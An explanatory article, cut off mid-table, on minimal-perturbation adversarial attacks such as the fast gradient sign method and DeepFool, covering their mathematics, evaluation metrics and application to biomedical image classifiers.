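# DeepFool, the fast gradient sign method and related minimal-perturbation attacks, and how they fare on biomedical images

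## Classifiers, gradients and the size of a perturbation

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered by a small, calculated change, called a perturbation, so that a classifier mislabels it. In images, the perturbation can be too faint for a person to notice. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018), a set of MIT lecture notes, shows a photograph of a pig that still looks like a pig after the change, although a neural network labels it an airliner. Of the many ways to calculate perturbations, two early ones still serve as points of comparison. The fast gradient sign method, from 2014, takes a single step. DeepFool, from 2015, repeatedly treats the classifier as linear and steps to the nearest boundary between labels. Researchers first tested both on handwritten digits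 and everyday photographs, and have since tried them on medical images, where a wrong label could lead to the wrong treatment.

A biomedical image classifier takes a scan, a slide or a photograph and returns a label that a clinician might use. Research on attacks repeatedly uses five kinds of image: chest X-rays, histology images (microscope pictures of stained tissue), dermoscopy images (magnified photographs of skin lesions), fundus photographs (pictures of the retina at the back of the eye) and mammograms (breast X-rays). The classifier often has only two labels to choose from. *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers* (2026) uses three typical datasets: 5,856 chest X-rays that show either pneumonia or a normal chest, 3,662 fundus photographs with or without diabetic eye disease severe enough for a referral, and 25,331 dermoscopy images of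 malignant or benign lesions. Other datasets have more classes. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026) uses a histology set of nine tissue types and CheXpert, a chest X-ray set that covers 14 findings.

### Images, scores and the decision boundary

A classifier takes an image as a list of numbers. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) uses the standard notation, in which a grey-scale image with h rows and w columns of pixels is a vector x with hw entries, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). A colour image has three entries per pixel, one each for red, green and blue. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, is therefore a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions. A perturbation r is a vector from the point x to another point, x + r.

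The classifier is a function f that takes this vector and returns one score per class. Its label for x is the class with the highest score. Many networks also pass their scores through a function called softmax, which turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1, so that people can read them as probabilities. Softmax keeps the order of the scores and so leaves the label alone. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest scores are equal; on either side of it the label differs. (CheXpert is an exception to this picture. One X-ray can show several findings at once, so each finding has its own threshold and its own boundary.)

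A toy case with four pixels makes this concrete. Suppose a classifier chooses between "pneumonia" and "normal", and the pneumonia score exceeds the normal score by

d(x) = x₁ − 2x₂ + 3x₃ − x₄ − 0.1.

For the image x = (0.2, 0.5, 0.7, 0.4) this lead is 0.8, so the label is "pneumonia". The decision boundary is the set of images where d(x) = 0. An attacker who wants the label "normal" has to push the lead below zero.

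### The gradient for training and the gradient for attack

A gradient lists, for each number in some set, how fast a quantity rises as that number increases. Training relies on the gradient of the loss, a measure of error that is large when the scores favour the wrong class. It takes this gradient with respect to the network's weights, the internal numbers that determine the scores, and moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. An attack holds the weights fixed and changes the pixels instead. Mądry and colleagues write the two as a matching pair of problems, with θ for the weights and y for the correct label:

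- Training: choose θ to minimise loss(θ, x, y).
- Attack: choose r, within some limit on its size, to maximise loss(θ, x + r, y).

The attack needs the input gradient, which is the gradient of the loss or of a score with respect to the pixels and is easy to compute. Grosse and Ba point out in *Optimizing the Input*, a University of Toronto lecture, that the calculations for ordinary training already include this gradient, although training does not use it. TensorFlow's tutorial *Adversarial example using FGSM* computes it in a few lines of code while holding the model's weights constant.

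In the toy classifier, the gradient of the lead with respect to the weights is the list of pixel values, (0.2, 0.5, 0.7, 0.4), and its gradient with respect to the pixels is the list of weights, (1, −2, 3, −1). Darkening the third pixel is therefore the quickest way to reach "normal" by changing a single pixel. Because this classifier is linear, its input gradient is the same for every image. In a deep network the input gradient changes with the pixels, so a gradient computed at x describes the network well only near x. Much of the difference between attacks lies in how they handle this change.

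### Measuring the change

A norm turns a perturbation into a single number for its size. Two norms dominate this literature. The L2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length of the arrow,

‖r‖₂ = √(r₁² + r₂² + … + rₙ²),

and the L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value,

‖r‖∞ = max(|r₁|, |r₂|, …, |rₙ|).

They can disagree about which of two perturbations is smaller. Take two ways of changing the toy image:

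| Perturbation | New lead | L2 norm | L-infinity norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = (0, 0, −0.3, 0) | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| b = (−0.2, 0.2, −0.2, 0.2) | −0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Both perturbations change the label to "normal". Perturbation a is smaller in the L2 norm because it leaves three pixels unchanged, while b is smaller in the L-infinity norm because it changes no pixel by more than 0.2.

The gap between the L2 and L-infinity norms widens with the number of pixels. Attackers often work under an L-infinity limit such as 8/255, which is eight of the 255 steps between black and white in an ordinary digital image. If they change every value in a 224 by 224 colour image by that much, the L2 norm is about 12.2. Changing one value from black to white gives an L2 norm of only 1 but far exceeds the L-infinity limit. Curl and colleagues describe an L-infinity limit of 2/255 as nearly imperceptible and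 one of 32/255 as clearly visible.

Published perturbation sizes also depend on how each paper scales them. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, divide the L2 norm of the perturbation by the L2 norm of the image and average the result over all images. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, square the L2 norm, divide by the number of pixel values and take the median. The two papers' figures therefore differ greatly even where the perturbations are similar. Neither measure accurately reflects what people notice, which Carlini and Wagner concede is true of every distance in common use. For example, a uniform brightening of an X-ray and a speckle pattern with the same L2 norm will not look equally strange to a radiologist.

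### The smallest perturbation, or any within a budget

Neither a nor b is the smallest change that would relabel the toy image. Finding the smallest is the minimal-perturbation problem, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues state as follows, with k(x) for the classifier's label:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to k(x + r) ≠ k(x).

The same problem makes sense with the L-infinity norm. An algorithm that tries to solve it is a minimum-norm attack, and DeepFool is one. The other common problem fixes the size in advance. Given a budget ε, the attacker looks for the perturbation that does the most damage within it:

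maximise loss(θ, x + r, y) subject to ‖r‖ ≤ ε.

Algorithms for this are fixed-budget attacks, and the fast gradient sign method is the simplest of them.

The two problems are closely related. Suppose that for five images the smallest perturbations that change the label have L2 norms of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.9 and 1.5. A perfect fixed-budget attack then succeeds on three of the five at ε = 0.5 and on four at ε = 1. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* that one run of a minimum-norm attack thus gives the result for every budget, whereas a fixed-budget attack needs a search over ε. They add that solving either problem exactly is usually intractable for a real network. Attacks therefore find approximate answers. A successful perturbation with norm 0.3 proves only that the true minimum is at most 0.3. A smaller one may exist, so a classifier may look robust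 only because the attack was poor.

The DeepFool condition compares the new label with the classifier's original label, even if the original was wrong. Other papers compare the new label with the correct one, so an image the classifier already gets wrong needs no perturbation. Carlini and Wagner note that for a classifier with 80% accuracy, an attacker who can pick the easiest wrong class needs a change of zero in 20% of cases. Including those zeros lowers the average perturbation size.

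Both problems above are untargeted, meaning that any change of label counts as success, whereas a targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label. With only two classes the distinction disappears, but the direction of the error still matters in medicine. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of a chest X-ray or fundus photograph altered to look normal, which could leave a disease undiagnosed. Making a healthy image look diseased does a different kind of harm, and an overall error count does not separate the two.

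### What the attacker has to work with

The input gradient is available only to someone who has the model. Attackers with less have to find perturbations by other means.

| What the attacker has | How the attacker finds a perturbation |
|---|---|
| The model and its gradients | Compute the input gradient directly |
| Output scores | Send in altered images and estimate the gradient from the way the scores move |
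| Output labels only | Start from a large change that already gives a wrong label, then shrink it while the label stays wrong |
| Training data only | Train a surrogate model on the data, attack that, and try the result on the target |
| Nothing | Attack some other available model and hope that the result carries over |

The top row is full access, or white-box access, and the other rows are forms of limited access. The last two rows depend on transfer, the tendency of a perturbation computed on one model to work against another. An attacker can also transfer a universal perturbation, a single fixed pattern that changes the label of many images.

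Papers define the terms below the top row differently. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, reserves "black-box" for attackers with minimal knowledge who can at most send queries. It uses "gray-box" for those in between, such as someone who knows the architecture but not the weights, or who holds data distributed like the training data. Dong and colleagues call an attack black-box even when the attacker has the training data. Black-box results from different papers may therefore involve attackers with very different knowledge and data.

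*CoRPA* (2025), a study of attacks on chest X-ray classifiers, considers it very unlikely that an attacker would know the internals of a medical diagnostic model. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) nonetheless tell researchers to assume full knowledge. Details of a model can leak, and a model that resists an attacker with full access will also resist one with less, though the reverse does not hold. Both positions are reasonable, because full-access experiments measure how fragile the classifier is, while estimating the danger to a hospital also requires knowing what an attacker could obtain and whether the attacker could alter the pixels on their way from the scanner to the model. Most experiments assume that the attacker can alter the pixels, as Carlini and colleagues point out.

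### Counting successes

Robust accuracy is the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack, at a stated perturbation size. Papers define attack success rate in more than one way. Dong and colleagues count only images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of more than 100 attack implementations, divides by all images and counts those the classifier had already mislabelled as successes, so its success rate is exactly 1 minus the robust accuracy.

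A classifier might label 800 of 1,000 images correctly. If an attack makes it mislabel 400 of those 800, and the other 200 stay wrong, robust accuracy is 40% (400 of 1,000). The success rate is 50% by the first definition (400 of 800) and 60% by the second (600 of 1,000). The second definition inflates the rate more when the classifier is weaker. If the classifier labels only 300 images correctly and the attack makes it mislabel 30 of them, the first definition gives 10% and the second gives 73%. The second definition does no harm if the paper also reports clean accuracy, the accuracy on unaltered images, because a reader can then convert one rate into the other.

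Medical studies do not always report clean accuracy, the accuracy on unperturbed images. Curl and colleagues count every input misclassified after perturbation as a success, including any that were misclassified before it. When the attacker had full access to their convolutional networks, the success rate stayed between 93.1% and 94.1% as the perturbation budget grew sixteenfold, from 2/255 to 32/255. They conclude that success and perturbation size capture different aspects of an attack. A simpler explanation is that the networks already misclassified most of the images. Their weights came from ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 classes, and the team did no further training on medical images, so there is little reason to expect correct labels even before the attack. A classifier that guessed at random among nine tissue types would show a success rate of 89% with no perturbation.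 The paper does not report clean accuracy, but running the same count at ε = 0 would test this explanation, because the attack could not have caused any errors found there.

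## 2013 to 2014: the first adversarial examples and the fast gradient sign method

People were altering inputs to get past classifiers long before anyone tried it on deep networks. Spammers, for example, add characters to their emails to get past filters. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2017) credits Biggio and colleagues with the first attempt to use gradients for this purpose, against a linear classifier, a support vector machine and a neural network. A person could easily see the changes they made to images of digits. In December 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues first reported that a deep network can fail on a change too small to see, and coined the term "adversarial example", in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*.

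### The L-BFGS attack

Szegedy and colleagues wanted the smallest perturbation, in the L2 norm, that gives an image x a chosen wrong label t and keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1. The condition on the label is hard to optimise directly, because a label jumps from one class to another and has no useful gradient. They replaced it with a penalty and minimised

c‖r‖₂ + loss(x + r, t), subject to every entry of x + r lying between 0 and 1.

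The loss is small when the scores favour t, so minimising the second term moves the image towards the wrong label, while minimising the first keeps it close to the original. The constant c balances the two terms. If it is too large, the perturbation is too weak to change the label, and if it is too small, the perturbation is bigger than necessary. The attack therefore solves the problem for different values of c, checking the label each time and searching for the smallest perturbation that changes it. For each value it uses L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that estimates a function's curvature from its recent gradients.

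The attack found adversarial examples for every network the team tried, from small digit classifiers to AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet competition. On MNIST, a set of 28 by 28 pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits, root mean square changes of about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale where black to white is 1, reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet the network still classified 51% of them correctly. The direction of a perturbation evidently matters much more than its size. Some perturbations also caused errors in networks with a different architecture or different training images.

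This attack is slow because, for each image, L-BFGS computes a new gradient at every iteration and the whole optimisation is repeated for each value of c. Szegedy and colleagues had already tried adversarial training, but it requires new adversarial examples throughout training, and generating them with L-BFGS was too slow for extensive experiments.

### Deriving the signed step

A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, took up the fixed-budget problem, with an L-infinity limit of ε, instead of searching for the smallest perturbation. They chose this norm because an ordinary digital image stores only 256 levels per pixel value, and a classifier should not change its answer when every pixel changes by less than the camera or file format can record.

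For a small perturbation, the loss is close to its linear approximation at x:

loss(x + r) ≈ loss(x) + g₁r₁ + g₂r₂ + … + gₙrₙ,

where g is the input gradient. The attacker controls only the sum. Under an L-infinity limit, each rᵢ can take any value from −ε to ε regardless of the others, so the attacker can maximise the terms one at a time. The term gᵢrᵢ is largest when rᵢ = ε if gᵢ is positive, and when rᵢ = −ε if gᵢ is negative. Together these choices give the fast gradient sign method:

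r = ε · sign(g).

The approximation predicts that the loss will rise by ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|).

The sizes of the gradient's entries don't matter because the limit applies to each pixel separately. Even a pixel with little influence should move as far as it can, since this doesn't restrict the others. Under an L2 limit, a large change to one pixel leaves less room for changes to the others, and the best perturbation is proportional to g itself. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) derive both directions from one general rule for norms.

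In the four-pixel classifier from the previous section, the lead of "pneumonia" over "normal" had the gradient (1, −2, 3, −1). The loss for "pneumonia" rises as that lead falls, so the step reverses the gradient's signs to give ε(−1, 1, −1, 1), which lowers the lead by 7ε. Perturbation b in the earlier table is this step with ε = 0.2, which took the lead from 0.8 to −0.6. Any ε above 0.8/7, or about 0.114, changes the label. Because this classifier is linear, no perturbation with an L-infinity norm below that threshold can change it.

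One backward pass is enough because backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients in a network, computes all n entries of g together. A forward pass computes the scores and the loss, and the backward pass then applies the chain rule from the loss through each layer to the pixels. Estimating the gradient by changing one value at a time would take over 150,000 forward passes for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. After the backward pass, the attacker takes the signs, multiplies by ε, adds the result to the image and clips any value outside the valid range, without any further search.

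### Small changes in many dimensions

A change of 2/255 per pixel can matter because a classifier adds up the effects of all the pixels. Suppose a score is linear and every weight is either 0.001 or −0.001. A signed step changes each of the n pixels by ε, matching the sign of its weight, so all the contributions have the same sign and the score shifts by ε × 0.001 × n. If the signs of the perturbation are random, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift is ε × 0.001 × √n.

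| Input | Number of values, n | Shift from signed step of 2/255 | Typical shift from random signs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit | 784 | 0.006 | 0.0002 | 28 |
| 32 by 32 colour image | 3,072 | 0.024 | 0.0004 | 55 |
| 224 by 224 colour image | 150,528 | 1.18 | 0.003 | 388 |

In the largest image, the two perturbations have the same L-infinity and L2 norms, but one moves the score 388 times as far as the other typically does, a ratio equal to the square root of the dimension.

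By the same arithmetic, training on noisy images should do little to protect a network, since random noise almost never points in the damaging direction. Goodfellow and colleagues checked this on MNIST. Their network misclassified 89.4% of signed-step examples when trained without noise. The error rate was 86.2% when they trained it with ε randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel, and 90.4% when they used noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε.

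### The first results

The paper's main tests used MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 colour photographs in ten classes. The softmax classifier in the table below computes linear scores and has no hidden layers. A maxout network is a deep network whose units each output the largest of several linear functions. An RBF network responds strongly only to inputs close to stored reference points.

| Classifier | Data | ε | Error rate under attack | Average confidence in the wrong labels |
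|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| RBF | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Convolutional maxout | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

Errors that existed before the attack contribute little to the MNIST maxout figure, because a comparable network misclassified only 0.94% of unaltered digits. The bigger concern is the budget, because an ε of 0.25 is a quarter of the way from black to white, or about 64/255, far above the recording precision that motivated the L-infinity limit. Goodfellow and colleagues defend it by arguing that MNIST pixels are nearly all ink or no ink, so people can still read the digits. That defence would not apply to an X-ray, where intermediate greys carry the information. The CIFAR-10 budget is on a different scale, because the team had preprocessed the images to a standard deviation of about 0.5.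 Their best-known example, a photograph that GoogLeNet (an ImageNet classifier) mislabelled, needed an ε of only 0.007, which matches the smallest step an 8-bit image can store.

The fast gradient sign method was fast enough to make adversarial training practical. Training a maxout network with new examples generated by the method throughout training reduced its error rate on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. These error rates cover only attacks made with the same single step.

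### Does linearity explain adversarial examples?

Szegedy and colleagues had suspected that deep networks are extremely nonlinear. They compared adversarial examples to the rational numbers, which lie arbitrarily close to every real number even though a randomly chosen real number is almost never rational. Goodfellow and colleagues instead proposed that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero for a negative one. Designers like such units because nearly linear behaviour makes a network easy to train. If a network is nearly linear, the sum in the table above applies to it too.

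Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of the signed step as their first evidence that linearity causes adversarial examples. They also varied ε for a single digit and plotted a maxout network's scores. The scores followed nearly straight segments, and the wrong label held over a wide range of ε, which would not happen if adversarial examples occurred only in tiny pockets. Linearity could also explain why adversarial examples transfer between models, because models trained on the same task should learn similar weights. On adversarial examples that fooled both the maxout network and a softmax classifier, the two gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the maxout and RBF networks.

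Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that this argument accounts for the change in the score but not for the score itself. If weights and pixel values keep the same distribution as an image gets larger, both the change and the score grow in proportion to n, so their ratio stays constant. A shift of 1.18 is enough to reverse a lead of 1 in the score, but has little effect on a lead of 50. Tanay and Griffin trained linear classifiers to tell 3s from 7s at 28 by 28 pixels and at 200 by 200. To make the classifiers mislabel 99% of the test digits, they needed perturbations with an L2 norm of 4.6 for the smaller images and 31 for the larger ones. Both amount to about 0.16 per pixel, although the larger images have 51 times as many pixels.

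Tanay and Griffin also constructed a linear problem with no adversarial examples. Each image had 100 by 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half and solid black or solid white in the right. A linear classifier separated the two classes perfectly, and moving an image to the boundary required turning its right half visibly grey. A linear classifier in 10,000 dimensions therefore doesn't necessarily have adversarial examples. They instead explain adversarial examples by proposing that real images fill only a thin region of pixel space. A boundary can separate the classes correctly inside that region but be tilted so that it passes very close to the images in directions along which real images hardly vary.

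Simon-Gabriel and colleagues answer the point about ratios. In a real network, standard initialisation makes the weights shrink like 1/√n as the number of inputs n grows, so a unit's output stays roughly the same size. A signed step shifts that output by about ε × n × 1/√n, or ε√n, so the shift grows relative to the output. With 150,528 inputs and ε = 2/255, the shift is about 3 for a unit whose output is typically around 1. Goodfellow and colleagues had argued that vulnerability grows with n. This analysis corrects the rate to √n but keeps their main conclusion.

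The team proved this scaling for a broad class of untrained ReLU networks, then tested whether it holds after training. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, and trained similar networks at each size. Accuracy did not depend on image size, but the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries grew with √n, and vulnerability rose with it. Strong adversarial training weakened the trend and eventually removed it. That may explain why Tanay and Griffin saw no effect of image size, since their training also penalised large weights and produced weight patterns that looked much the same at both resolutions.

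Proofs about random networks support the same view. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, show that one step along the gradient, only about 1/√n as long as the input, flips the sign of the output. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the result to other activation functions. A network can evidently be vulnerable in this way without having learned anything, though neither proof covers trained networks.

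A more direct test goes against the linear explanation. A ReLU network is made of many linear pieces, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) gives an algorithm that finds every piece along a straight line between two images. Taken literally, the explanation implies that an image and its signed-step counterpart lie on the same piece, but the line between them crossed many. In one comparison of normally trained networks, it crossed a median of 1.36 times as many pieces as a line of equal length in a random direction. The gradient along the line differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250% on average.

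These results rule out the strict claim that a network is linear between an image and its adversarial example. But the gradient at an image is still a good guide to how vulnerable the network is to very small changes. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found an almost exact relationship between average gradient size and vulnerability at an ε of 0.5% of the pixel range, a fiftieth of the ε used for MNIST above. A signed step can also succeed on a curved surface, because the loss only has to rise overall, not steadily.

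No explanation for adversarial examples is generally accepted. The survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) describes linearity and boundary tilting as competing hypotheses. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) finds that vulnerability depends on dimension, but that key assumptions behind the existing geometric theories fail in practice. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) attributes adversarial examples to the high dimensionality of what it calls machine perceptual manifolds. It also rejects the idea that networks fail only on inputs unlike real data, because researchers have found adversarial examples among realistic inputs.

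### Where a single step fails

The signed step is exact for a linear classifier. On logistic regression, a linear model with two classes, it raised the error rate in distinguishing 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. In a deep network, the gradient at x can be a poor guide to the loss at x + r. Suppose that changing one pixel by r changes the loss by 0.5r − 20r². The gradient at r = 0 is positive, so the method adds the full ε. At ε = 8/255 the loss falls by about 0.004, although a smaller change in the same direction, 0.0125, would have raised it by 0.003.

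Something similar seems to happen on real photographs. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, attacked Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, on all 50,000 validation images. The smallest values of ε they tried, starting at 2/255, halved its accuracy. Accuracy then stayed roughly level up to 32/255 and approached zero only at 128/255, when people could no longer recognise the images either. A linear score would have kept changing in proportion to ε. Iterated versions of the method, which recompute the gradient after each small step, lowered accuracy further at moderate values of ε.

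Gradients can also be uninformative. When the softmax probability of the correct class is so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1, the computed gradient of the usual loss is zero, and so is its sign. In other networks, adversarial training with the single step can make the gradient large but misleading. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) compared an ordinary Inception v3 with one trained on single-step examples. They attacked both with a variant of the signed step that moves the image towards the class with the lowest score. They also tried using half the perturbation budget for a random step before computing the gradient.

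| Attack with ε = 16/256 | Error rate, ordinary Inception v3 | Error rate, after single-step adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| Signed step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Random step, then signed step | 80.0% | 64.8% |

The random step exposes the second network's vulnerability, which the signed step alone almost entirely misses. Training had created sharp curvature around each image, so the gradient there pointed in a direction of little use to the attack. The network's average gradient was larger than the ordinary network's (0.17 against 0.10), so it had not simply become flat. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) tracks this problem, known as gradient masking, during training. Single-step and iterated attacks raise the loss by similar amounts at first, but later the single step raises it far less. A low error rate under the fast gradient sign method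 is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

The user also has to choose ε. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016) explain in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* that a larger ε makes an error more likely but also makes the change easier to see. No value guarantees an error. Apart from any clipping, the method changes every pixel with a nonzero gradient by the full ε, so an image that needed a change of 0.01 still gets 0.25 if that is the setting. The size of the perturbation therefore depends on the user's choice and is a poor measure of the distance to the decision boundary. Trying several values of ε for each image helps, but it only finds the shortest successful step in one direction, and the boundary may be closer in another.

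## 2015: DeepFool and repeated linear approximation

For each image, DeepFool calculates both the direction and the distance to move, so the user doesn't have to choose ε. It revises both as the gradient changes along the way. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, at the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne in Switzerland, released the algorithm in November 2015 and presented it at the computer vision conference CVPR the next year. They mainly wanted to measure how robust a classifier is at a given image, for which the distance from the image to the nearest decision boundary is a natural metric. L-BFGS was too slow to estimate this distance on large datasets, and they considered the signed step too coarse.

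### The exact answer for a linear classifier

Suppose a linear classifier has two classes, and let f(x) = w·x + b be the lead of one class over the other, so that the label depends only on the sign of f. A perturbation r changes the lead by w·r. Split r into a part parallel to w and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part makes r longer without changing the lead, so the shortest perturbation has no such part. It must equal −t·w for some number t, which lowers the lead by t‖w‖₂². The lead reaches zero when t = f(x)/‖w‖₂², so

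r = −f(x) w / ‖w‖₂², with L2 norm |f(x)| / ‖w‖₂.

The point x + r is the orthogonal projection of x onto the boundary.

In the four-pixel classifier, the lead is 0.8 and w is (1, −2, 3, −1), with a squared length of 15. The formula gives r = (−0.053, 0.107, −0.160, 0.053), with an L2 norm of 0.207. The smallest signed step that reaches the boundary changes each pixel by 0.114 and has an L2 norm of 0.229. However, the signed step has a smaller L-infinity norm, 0.114 against 0.160, because the projection changes each pixel in proportion to its weight.

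### Relinearising at each new point

In a deep network f is not linear, but near any point xᵢ it is close to its linear approximation,

f(xᵢ + r) ≈ f(xᵢ) + ∇f(xᵢ)·r,

where ∇f is the input gradient of the lead. DeepFool applies the projection formula to this approximation:

1. Compute f and its gradient at the current point xᵢ.
2. Move to xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ − f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)/‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₂².
3. Stop if the label has changed. Otherwise go back to step 1.

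The perturbation is the sum of all the moves. Step 2 uses the value of f as well as its gradient, so the algorithm doesn't need an ε. The move is longer when the lead is larger or the gradient is shallower.

A case with two pixel values, x and y, is small enough to follow by hand. Let

f(x, y) = x² + 4y² − 4,

which is zero on an ellipse, positive outside it and negative inside. The attack starts outside, at (2, 2), where f = 16 and the gradient (2x, 8y) is (4, 16). The squared length of the gradient is 272, so the first move is −(16/272)·(4, 16), or (−0.235, −0.941).

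| Moves made | Point | f | Length of the last move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 2) | 16 | |
| 1 | (1.765, 1.059) | 3.60 | 0.970 |
| 2 | (1.614, 0.697) | 0.547 | 0.392 |
| 3 | (1.571, 0.623) | 0.023 | 0.085 |
| 4 | (1.569, 0.620) | 0.00005 | 0.004 |

The total perturbation is (−0.431, −1.380), with an L2 norm of 1.446. The closest point of the ellipse to (2, 2) is (1.386, 0.721), at a distance of 1.419, so DeepFool's perturbation is about 2% longer than the minimum.

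### Crossing the boundary

None of the points in the table is inside the ellipse. The function curves upwards, so its linear approximation is always too low, and each move stops just short of the ellipse. If a move changes the two coordinates by u and v, the new value of f is exactly u² + 4v², which cannot be negative. In exact arithmetic the loop would never end here, because the label never changes.

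Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues noticed that their algorithm often converges to a point on the boundary. To cross it, they multiply the final perturbation by 1 + η, with η = 0.02. On the ellipse, this overshoot gives the point (1.561, 0.592), where f is −0.16, and increases the L2 norm from 1.446 to 1.475, about as much as the poor choice of endpoint added.

Software applies the overshoot differently. *deepfool.py*, a short implementation for the PyTorch library, applies the factor of 1.02 before every check of the label and computes the next gradient at the resulting point. This makes each move 2% longer, and later moves correct for the excess in earlier ones. On the ellipse, this version crosses the boundary at the fourth move with an L2 norm of about 1.446, so the overshoot adds almost nothing to the norm. The code also adds 0.0001 to the length of every move, which keeps the moves from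 shrinking to zero, and stops after 50 iterations. The attack library CleverHans has the same default limit and overshoot, and clips the result to the valid pixel range, which the published algorithm does not do. Results reported for "DeepFool" in two papers may therefore come from slightly different attacks.

### Newton's method and the missing guarantee

DeepFool for two classes is a version of Newton's method, the standard way to solve an equation f = 0 by repeatedly following the tangent to zero. With one unknown, the tangent crosses zero at a single point, but with 150,528 unknowns and one equation, the linear approximation is zero on a whole hyperplane, so the method needs a rule for choosing a point on it. DeepFool chooses the point nearest the current image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out that numerical analysts already knew this rule as the normal flow method.

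Newton's method converges quickly near a solution. Polyak and Tremba (2017), in *Solving underdetermined nonlinear equations by Newton-like method*, prove that the remaining error is then roughly squared at each step if the gradient does not change too quickly or become too small. In the third column of the ellipse table, for example, f falls from 0.547 to 0.023 and then to 0.00005. This probably helps explain why DeepFool needed fewer than three iterations on average in the 2015 experiments. Another reason may be that the networks were nearly linear over such short distances. If a ReLU network had only one linear piece between the image and the boundary, a single step would be exact.

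Polyak and Tremba also state that the solution need not be the closest one to the starting point. The perturbation to the closest point on the ellipse is perpendicular to the boundary, while DeepFool's is about 15 degrees away from perpendicular. Its first move was perpendicular to the curve f = 16, which runs in a different direction from the boundary, and the later moves do not undo this. DeepFool chooses each move as the best one for the current approximation from the current point, without considering the distance back to the original image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call the procedure greedy and say that it is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation, though they believe its answers are good approximations.

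The known guarantees for DeepFool cover only whether it reaches the boundary. *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) proves that it converges to a boundary point for a two-class model if the boundary is near enough, the gradient changes smoothly and the gradient's length stays above some minimum. The proof doesn't cover the angle at which DeepFool reaches the boundary, which the paper found to be far from perpendicular on larger networks. ReLU units and max-pooling make the gradient jump, as *An Efficient and Margin-Approaching Zero-Confidence Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2019) notes, so the smoothness condition fails for many real networks.

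Curvature matters less for an image close to the boundary, because the gradient at the image points in nearly the same direction as the gradient at the closest boundary point. *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks* (Brau, Rossolini and colleagues, 2022) uses this to bound the error of distance estimates. DeepFool should therefore be most accurate for the images that are easiest to attack, and least accurate for robust classifiers, where the boundary is further away.

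### More than two classes

With more than two classes, the label changes as soon as any other class catches up with the current one. For each other class k, let gₖ be the score gap (the current class's score minus the score of k) and let wₖ be the gradient difference (the gradient of k's score minus the gradient of the current class's score). If the classifier is linear, the boundary with class k is at an L2 distance of

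gₖ / ‖wₖ‖₂.

DeepFool computes this for every class, picks the class with the smallest value and moves to that boundary:

r = gₖ wₖ / ‖wₖ‖₂².

This is exact for a linear classifier. The region with the current label is then a polyhedron, with a flat face for each bordering class, and the shortest way out is through the nearest face. In a deep network the faces are curved, so DeepFool builds a new polyhedron at each iteration from the scores and gradients at the current point. The nearest class may change between iterations.

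The class with the second-highest score isn't always the nearest. Suppose a linear classifier of tissue slides takes only two pixels as input and labels an image "tumour". The gaps and gradient differences for three other labels might be as follows.

| Other label | Score gap | Gradient difference | L2 distance | L-infinity distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debris | 1.0 | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.00 | 0.71 |
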